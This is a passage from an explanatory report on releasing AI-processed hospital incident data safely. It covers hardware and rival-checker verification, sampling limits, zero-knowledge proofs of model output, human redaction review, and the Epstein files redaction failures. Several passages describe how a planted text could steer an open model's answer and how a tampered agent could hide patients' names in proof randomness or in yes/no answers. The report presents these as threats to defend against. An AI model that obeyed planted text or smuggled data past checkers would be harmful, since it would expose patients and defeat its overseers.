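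A dishonest party could also keep appealing with small changes until one succeeds. The designers propose a public list of all appeals, in which a model describes each successful change in a few words. For the hospital, this list would be a second release, and a far larger one than the answer, because five freely chosen words can carry up to 78 bits. It would be safer to have the model choose from a fixed list of reasons.

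The most serious objection is to using an open model. Both sides want to inspect the model, but anyone who can do so can also run a private copy and refine a planted text until it reliably produces the answer they want. The Google researchers raise the same concern. Here the hospital supplies the reports, so it could put such a text in any report about a pump. The hardware would then certify that the model ran exactly as agreed, even though the planted text had manipulated its answer.

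The designers propose checking for planted instructions and using contracts to punish whoever plants them. A closed model would be harder to practise against, but then one side has to trust whoever built it, and a false alarm from a rigged model could serve as a signal. Another option is to run five models from different developers and release only the majority's answer, so that a wrong answer gets out only if at least three fail together. The hospital can also commit to its reports before the two sides choose a model, so that it can't tailor a text to that model, although a text that fools one model may fool others.

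The box also has no information about reports that nobody puts into it. The designers therefore suggest that an independent evaluator with wide access help choose the questions and return regularly to check that the box still receives the right data. At the hospital, this evaluator could compare the box's input with the reports in the system where wards file them.

### Checkers for two sides that share no trusted chip

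Cankaya's design for rival states, in which each side brings its own checker, works like this:

1. Devices on the network cables of a data centre hash the traffic that passes. Only the hashes go to the other side, and the owner keeps the traffic.
2. Later, the other side picks some of the hashes at random.
3. The owner enters the matching records into an isolated room in its own building. At least three checkers there receive identical copies: one that the owner trusts, one that the other side trusts, and one from a third party.
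4. Each checker confirms that the records match the hashes, repeats the computation and judges whether the agreement allowed it.
5. A result leaves the room only if the checkers agree, and both sides see the same output.

When a checker has a fast, untrusted machine repeat the computation, it gives the machine the inputs but not the owner's claimed result, so the machine can't just copy it.

The owner fails the test if it can't produce a record that matches its hash. If a repeated computation gives a different result, the two sides investigate, because the cause could be a false claim or a technical fault. They also investigate if the checkers disagree.

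This design does more than the others to ensure a complete record, because the devices record whatever crosses the cable rather than what the owner chooses to hand over. That works only if nothing bypasses the cable, so Cankaya also requires guards, inspections and defences against hidden radio and power-line signals.

Cankaya presents all this as a working draft and asks readers to find its mistakes. Companies already sell optical splitters, one-way links and devices that copy network traffic, and Cankaya has built a prototype that reproduces a small model's arithmetic exactly. CIVET, TRIS and TrustGuard are precedents for restricting or checking what leaves. But nobody has yet built the fixed-circuit version of the device that would strip hidden signals from the traffic, and engineers still have to test the arrangement of rival checkers and try to break it.

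The hospital and the university could use a much simpler version. Each could install its own computer, with its own copy of the redaction checker, in the secure environment. A report would leave only if it passed the check on both computers.

### How much a random sample can show

Repeating every computation would roughly double the work, so Cankaya's checkers examine only a sample. Suppose a share p of the records is flawed. One record picked at random is sound with probability 1 − p. If the checkers pick n records independently, all of them are sound with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of finding at least one flawed record is therefore

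1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If 1% of the records are flawed and the checkers examine 300, they have a 95.1% chance of finding at least one flawed record (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰).

| Records examined | Chance of finding a flaw if 1% are flawed | If 0.1% are flawed |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63.4% | 9.5% |
| 300 | 95.1% | 25.9% |
| 1,000 | 99.996% | 63.2% |
| 3,000 | Almost 100% | 95.0% |

The formula does not include the total number of records, so a sample of 300 is as informative about a billion records as about a million. This makes the method attractive for large data centres.

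The formula assumes that the owner committed to the records before learning which ones the other side would pick, and that the checker recognises every flaw. If the checker recognises only half of the flaws, p is effectively 0.5%, and the chance of finding at least one falls from 95.1% to 77.8%.

Sampling can show that flaws are uncommon, but it often misses rare ones. If five of the hospital's 10,000 reports are forgeries, a sample of 300 has only a 14% chance of including any of them. If only one report were forged, the checkers would have to examine 9,500 to be 95% sure of finding it. Cankaya argues that a state that wants to cheat in secret must avoid being caught even once, so a modest chance of detection may deter it if the penalty is high. The same threat might deter a hospital from altering reports on purpose, but it wouldn't prevent an honest mistake that exposes one patient.

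### Proving what a model computed

A *zero-knowledge proof* lets someone verify that a computation gave a certain result without seeing its private inputs. It relies on mathematics instead of a trusted chip. In the hospital's case, the proof would show that the model, given its instructions and the reports, produced the answer, without revealing the reports.

The recipient can check the result without repeating the work. Most of a language model's work consists of adding up products of numbers, and a protocol called *sumcheck* reduces a claim about a huge sum to a claim about a single value. Take the function

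g(x, y) = 2 + 3x + 5y + 4xy

and suppose the prover claims that its values add up to 28 over the four cases where x and y are each 0 or 1.

1. The prover adds up the cases for y, leaves x open, and sends the result, s(x) = 9 + 10x. The verifier checks that s(0) + s(1) = 9 + 19 = 28.
2. The verifier picks a random value for x, say 6, and calculates s(6) = 69. The prover must now send g(6, y), which is t(y) = 20 + 29y. The verifier checks that t(0) + t(1) = 20 + 49 = 69.
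3. The verifier picks a random y, say 3. The formula for t gives 107, and so does g(6, 3).

A prover who claims a false total has to send a false line in step 1. Two different lines cross at most once, so if the verifier picks x at random from billions of values, a later step will almost certainly expose the false claim. Each round halves the number of terms, so 30 rounds are enough for a sum of about a billion terms. In a real proof, the last value comes from a commitment to the model's weights and intermediate results, and random numbers hide what the messages would otherwise reveal.

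These proofs took a lot of computing time until recently. Xia and colleagues report that zkLLM, a system from 2024, needed 803 seconds to prove one pass of a 13-billion-parameter model over 2,048 tokens. Two systems from November 2026 are much faster. One is FlashProve, which Anthropic built with researchers from EPFL, MIT and StarkWare, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026). Solberg describes the other in *Sable* (2026).

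| System | Parameters in the model | Tokens proved per second on one GPU | Size of the proof | Hides the weights? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | 13 billion | 2.6 | Under 0.2 MB | Yes |
| Sable | 32 billion | 44 | 135 MiB for 4,096 tokens | No |
| FlashProve | 400 billion, about 17 billion used per token | 110 | 18.8 MB for 1,024 tokens | Yes |

Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) reports that an earlier system needed 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens from the model that FlashProve uses, while FlashProve needs about nine seconds. The systems used different hardware, so the comparison is rough. Proving still takes 72 to 94 times as much GPU time as running the model normally. For Sable, it takes 41 to 50 times as much, and Solberg puts the cost of proving a 4,096-token request at 6.4 cents.

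Both systems prove the output of a version of the model that uses only whole numbers, which sometimes behaves differently from the usual version. In Solberg's tests of the 32-billion-parameter model, the two versions agreed on the most likely token at 86.3% of positions. The hospital would have to use the whole-number version for the actual work and test how well it handles incident reports.

FlashProve also accepts at most 1,024 tokens, and by default a proof covers only the next token. This would severely limit summaries, but it is enough for a yes/no question about a short report. One GPU could prove the answers for all 10,000 reports in about 26 hours. The researcher would then know that the agreed model had answered "no" for every report under the root, which is much better evidence than the hospital's assurance. Proving the answers for a random sample of 300 reports would take about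 47 minutes.

Anyone who checks a FlashProve proof needs both the question and the answer, and here the question includes the confidential report. The hospital would need a version that also hides the report. Sable can't provide this because its proofs reveal values from inside the computation.

The proof is also a release, and at 18.8 MB it can hold 150 million bits, while the hospital's policy allows 20 bits for all the yes/no answers together. A tampered program could hide patients' names in the random numbers that conceal the weights. The hospital should therefore check the proofs inside the secure environment, which takes about 17 seconds per proof on an ordinary processor, and release only the verdict. The researcher could supply the computer that checks the proofs, as in Cankaya's design, so that they can trust the verdict, as long as the hospital controls what leaves that computer.

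Even 10,000 valid proofs would not show that the model's answers about the reports are correct. A nurse may have written that a pump "ran dry again", and the model may not have counted that as a failure. To find such errors, the hospital can let an independent auditor read a random sample of the committed reports and check the model's answers. The researcher could also write some invented reports with known answers and have the hospital mix them in before the model runs. If the model misses a tenth of the invented failures, the researcher has good reason to doubt its "no" answers about the real reports.

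## Human review and the decision to release

Valid proofs show that the agreed model ran, but someone at the hospital still has to decide whether to release its output. People have knowledge that the checkers lack. A ward manager may remember the organ builder, and a press officer may know that a local paper covered his fall. In Anthropic's pilot, staff who read every cluster summary removed or edited up to 3.3% of them. But reviewers get tired, hurry and follow suggestions, so the hospital needs to measure how much they catch before relying on them.

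### What 500 reviewers missed in the Epstein files

A US law of 19 November 2025 gave the Justice Department 30 days to publish its files on Jeffrey Epstein, a financier and convicted sex offender, while protecting the identities of his victims. The department missed the deadline. On 5 January the U.S. Department of Justice (2026) told a court that it had posted 12,285 documents and still had more than two million to review. By the end of that month it had released nearly 3.5 million pages.

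The U.S. Department of Justice's *Epstein Files Transparency Act* (2026), a letter to Congress, describes the review. More than 500 lawyers and other staff did the first review. A group of 40 lawyers then checked samples of their work and told the reviewers about common mistakes. For material under a New York court order, lawyers also read every document in which a search had found a known victim's name, the most sensitive types of document, and a random sample of the rest.

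The plan was reasonable, but the reviewers had very little time. In one division they had to review 1,000 pages a day, according to Bloomberg Law's *DOJ’s Epstein Files Staffing Surge Beset by ‘Very Rocky Start’* (2026). That is 29 seconds a page over an eight-hour day. More than two thirds of the division's 232 reviewers missed that daily quota.

The Wall Street Journal's *Epstein Files Release Exposes Names of at Least 43 Victims* reports that journalists searched the published files for the full names of 47 victims and found 43. Several names appeared more than 100 times. Two of the victims' lawyers had given the department a list of 350 names in early December, and they said the department had failed to run a basic search for those names to verify its redactions. The searches described in the department's letter selected documents for people to review. The lawyers wanted a search of the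 finished files, which is also the last step in the hospital's redaction process.

Deputy Attorney General Todd Blanche said the errors affected 0.001% of the material, which would be about 30 of the three million pages in the January release. That is hard to reconcile with the Journal's findings. The redaction had failed for 91% of the names the Journal checked, a rate that counts people instead of pages.

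A search for full names would have missed some of the failures. WYSU's *DOJ admits redaction errors in Epstein docs* (2026) describes cases where a victim's first name appeared in one document and the surname in another. Victims and their lawyers also pointed out nicknames, email addresses and relatives' names that the department had not known to look for. The Independent's *Epstein files reveal sensitive private information despite redaction efforts* reports that reviewers blacked out nearly all of a set of more than 100 photos of a young woman but left her face visible in the last one.

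In February the department said it had temporarily withdrawn about 9,500 documents, according to Inquisitr, which cites Business Insider. The department took documents down whenever a victim raised a concern, so not all of them contained a mistake. One was a scanned file of more than 80 pages in which the reviewer had missed a single first name.

The reviewers also removed too much. They apparently blacked out "Joseph" in the caption of a nativity scene and a dog's name in an email, The Independent reports. They left out 16 documents because someone had wrongly coded them as duplicates, according to the Washington Examiner. *Justice Department under scrutiny for revealing victim info and concealing possible enablers* (Herb, Lee and Robertson, 2026) found that names of people who may have helped Epstein meet women had been redacted. The department replied that every fully redacted name belonged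 to a victim, and that some victims had later become participants. A release policy has to settle in advance how to treat people who are both. The hospital's policy does so by protecting everyone in a report, including a nurse who caused the accident and was hurt in it.

There is no good evidence that AI caused these errors. According to a sworn declaration, the review software was Everlaw, which offers generative AI tools, but Raw Story's *DOJ’s 'egregious' Jeffrey Epstein redactions flagged by legal expert* (2026) says it was unclear whether reviewers had used those tools. The department blamed "technical or human error", according to the Associated Press' *Government says its fixing thousands of documents in Epstein related files* (2026).

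### When the reviewer starts from a machine's suggestion

US Customs and Border Protection plans to use AI to help answer the public's freedom-of-information requests for government records. Google's tools would recommend what to black out, and staff would review the recommendations. Engadget's *The US government plans to use AI to help redact documents*, which draws on reporting by The Washington Post, says the plan covers about 100,000 to 140,000 requests.

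The agency expects to save a lot of time. Its parent department, Homeland Security, received more than a million requests in fiscal 2025 and ended the year with 245,572 pending, according to FedScoop's *Homeland Security plans to add more AI to FOIA processing*. Nearly 100 of the department's information specialists have left since January 2025. Abigail Kunkler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, told FedScoop that such losses limit how carefully staff can check an AI's work. Kunkler also expects a model trained on past responses to copy the agencies' habit of redacting too much.

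Yildirim (2026), in *Trump Admin Is Reportedly Giving FOIA Requests an AI Makeover*, quotes a freedom-of-information expert who fears that AI will become "a very powerful tool for secrecy". This could happen without anyone intending it. If a reviewer accepts an AI suggestion that exposes someone, that person may find out and complain, but a requester can't see what is under a needless redaction and has little to complain about. Reviewers who hear only about exposures will learn to accept every redaction the AI suggests.

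*Automation bias* is the tendency to trust a machine's suggestion over one's own judgement. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system, 12 of which were wrong on purpose. The least experienced radiologists chose the right category about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 46%.

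Reading a scan is different from reading an incident report, so these numbers don't carry over to redaction. The effect might be smaller there, or it might be larger, because a page with ten words already marked looks finished and draws the reviewer's attention to what the model found, when the reviewer's main job is to find what it missed.

A reviewer who accepts every suggestion from the model within 20 seconds adds very little. One remedy is to have the reviewer mark the report before seeing the model's marks. This takes longer, but any disagreement between the two shows where to look. If the hospital can't do this for every report, it can do it for a random selection. It can also plant mistakes in the model's marks, both missed details and needless masks, and count how many the reviewers correct.

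### How research data centres clear results

*Trusted research environments* have dealt with a similar problem for years. These are secure systems where approved researchers analyse confidential data, such as health or tax records, and take away only results that staff have cleared. Many of them follow the *Five Safes*, a set of questions that the UK's Office for National Statistics developed in the early 2000s:

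- *Safe projects:* is this a proper use of the data?
- *Safe people:* can the researchers be trusted to use it properly?
- *Safe settings:* does the system prevent unauthorised access and copying?
- *Safe data:* how much could the data themselves reveal?
- *Safe outputs:* could the results identify anyone?

No single safeguard has to be perfect, because they support each other. But the hospital's agent weakens the second one. A human researcher has been trained, has signed an agreement and could lose their career for deliberately leaking data. None of this applies to an untrusted model, so the hospital has to rely more on the setting and the output check.

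The staff who check outputs start with simple rules for tables. A common one requires every figure to cover at least ten people. Another catches totals that one person dominates. Suppose the hospital wants to publish the total compensation it paid for accidents on one ward. It made 12 payments totalling €560,000: one of €500,000, one of €40,000 and ten of €2,000. The table passes the ten-person rule, but the person who received €40,000 can subtract their own payment from the total and estimate the largest payment at €520,000, which is only 4% too high.

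SACRO, short for Semi-Automated Checking of Research Outputs, is a set of free tools that apply such rules by software. By default, one of its rules rejects a total if the two largest contributions make up more than 90% of it. Here they make up 96%. The process works as follows:

1. The researcher produces tables and statistical models with SACRO's versions of the usual commands.
2. The software applies the rules and marks whatever fails. It can also blank out the cells concerned.
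3. A researcher who thinks a failed result is harmless can ask for an exception and give a reason.
4. A member of staff sees each result next to the outcome of the rules and the researcher's reason, then approves or rejects it.

The software does the arithmetic, which people do slowly and badly, and leaves the exceptions to a person. Staff still have to look for tables that are harmless separately but reveal someone when one is subtracted from the other, as the two counts of falls on ward 7 did. The rules apply only to numbers, so the hospital could use them if the researcher later asked for exact tables, but not to decide whether a redacted report identifies the organ builder.

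### How many clean documents are enough

The hospital is releasing only 50 redacted reports, so its staff can read them all. If it later wanted to release all 10,000, they would probably have to check a sample. They would use the same calculation that Cankaya's checkers rely on, but solve it for how many bad reports could remain when the sample contains none.

If a share p of the reports is bad, a random sample of n is clean with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that is still plausible, at the usual 95% level, is the one that makes this probability 5%:

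(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3.

| Reports read, all clean | Upper limit on the share of bad reports | Bad reports there could be in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 300 |
| 300 | 1% | 100 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 30 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 |

So even after reading 300 reports and finding no problem, the hospital could still expose people in 100 others by releasing them. The actual number may be far lower, or zero, but the hospital can't tell that from the sample.

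If the readers catch only a share s of the bad reports, the limit becomes roughly 3/(n × s). For a sample of 300 and readers who catch half of the planted mistakes, the limit would rise to 2%, or 200 reports.

A single failure in 300 raises the limit to about 1.6%. The hospital should then find out why the failure happened, correct that kind of mistake throughout the collection and draw a new sample. It must not correct only that report and count the sample as clean, or keep drawing samples from unchanged reports until one passes. If 1% of the reports are bad, one sample of 300 has a 5% chance of being clean, but ten such samples have about a 40% chance of including at least one that is clean.

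Random sampling also works poorly for small groups of high-risk reports. Suppose 500 of the 10,000 reports describe a very unusual accident, a child, or a case that reached the press. A sample of 300 would include about 15 of these, and even if all 15 were clean, about 90 of the 500 could still be bad. The hospital should sample such reports separately or read all of them. The Justice Department's extra review in New York similarly combined sensitive categories with a random sample.

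### Refusing a release, and living with a leak

The hospital should write down its grounds for refusal before anyone sees the results, because a reviewer with a researcher waiting will be tempted to find reasons to approve. It should hold back a report if a required check failed or did not run, if a tester narrowed the report's subject to three people or fewer, or if two reviewers disagree and nobody can settle the question. It should also refuse when too little useful content remains to justify any risk. If a deadline passes before the review is complete, the hospital should not release the unread reports.

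Refusing to release a report can itself reveal information. The hospital could prepare 60 reports and send 50 of those that pass, so that the researcher doesn't learn which ones failed. It should tell the researcher about this selection, because the most unusual accidents will be missing.

For every release, the hospital should log the versions of the model and the instructions, the spans the model suggested, what the reviewers changed, how long the review took, the results of the attacks, and who approved the release and why. It should also keep an exact copy of what it sent. If a patient complains a year later, the hospital can tell whether the text came from this release and which other reports went through the same faulty step. The log gathers the most sensitive passages in one place, so it has to stay inside the secure environment.

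Logs cannot undo a leak. The Justice Department took documents down when victims flagged them and aimed to repost corrected versions within 24 to 36 hours, according to WABE's *Justice Department says it's taken down Epstein-related files*. Five survivors are now suing the government and say AI tools kept circulating their information after officials had removed much of it from public view. IBTimes UK's *Judge Allows Epstein Survivors' Privacy Lawsuit to Proceed* reports that a judge let their claim go ahead on 24 November 2026, without deciding whether the department had broken the law.

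Anyone who saved the first version of a file can compare it with the corrected copy and see exactly which words the department considered sensitive. If one of the hospital's redacted reports leaks a name, the hospital should therefore ask its three recipients to delete the file and confirm that they have done so before it sends a replacement. It should stop all other releases from the same process, search them for the same mistake, and tell the people affected what got out and to whom. Under the EU's data protection law, it would usually also have 72 hours to inform the regulator. The hospital should not leave the searching to the people affected, as happened in the Epstein case, where victims had to find their own names and some submitted more than 100 links, according to The Wall Street Journal.

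### The hospital's decision

**Yes/no answers.** A reviewer can confirm a "yes" by reading the sentence that the agent quotes as evidence. A "no" has no sentence to quote, and even if reviewers check a sample of 300 reports and find nothing the agent missed, it may have overlooked many others. For the question about pumps, staff need to check only last year's reports from the children's wards. If there were 400, for example, they could read them all in about 13 hours at two minutes each. For broader questions, they will have to search for likely words, read a sample and accept some uncertainty. If an answer fails the check, the hospital should hold the whole batch, because withholding only that answer would show the researcher where the problem was.

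**Redacted reports.** With a tool that catches 99% of identifiers, about five of the 50 reports would still contain an identifier the tool missed. A reader who notices four in five of these identifiers would leave one in. A second reader helps most if they know different things from the first, so the hospital could pair someone from the ward with someone who has never worked there. If each reader spends ten minutes on a report, the two need about 17 hours in total.

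With the summary, even a careful reviewer can do harm. The privacy guarantee depends on the noise added to the counts, so nobody who has seen the reports should edit the text. If a reviewer adds the chapel organ as an example, the summary exposes Mr Webb. If a reviewer deletes a noisy count because the true number is one, the omission reveals this. The reviewer should check that the software counted at most three reports for each patient and added the right amount of noise, and then compare the text only with the noisy counts.

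The decision record for the three outputs could look like this:

| Output | The hospital refuses or holds it if | Risk that someone must accept |
|---|---|---|
| 20 yes/no answers | Any answer fails its check (hold the whole batch) | A "no" may be wrong, and a tampered agent may have hidden a message in answers that nobody checked |
| 50 redacted reports | Someone can narrow a report to three people or fewer, or a check did not run | A colleague may recognise a patient, and a stronger model may identify one later |
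| Public summary | The noise or the limit for each patient was wrong | Nurses who appear in many reports have weaker protection, and false or mislabelled reports may distort the counts |

A named person with authority over the data should sign the record, and it should not be the person who promised the researcher the material. A signature under "all checks passed" would hide what that person is accepting, so the entry for the redacted reports might read:

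> Two readers and all the testers failed to identify anyone in these 50 reports. Staff who were on the ward may still recognise a patient, and we cannot recall the reports once the recipients have copied them. I accept this risk because the research may prevent further overdoses, and the summary leaves out the rare accidents that the researchers need to study.
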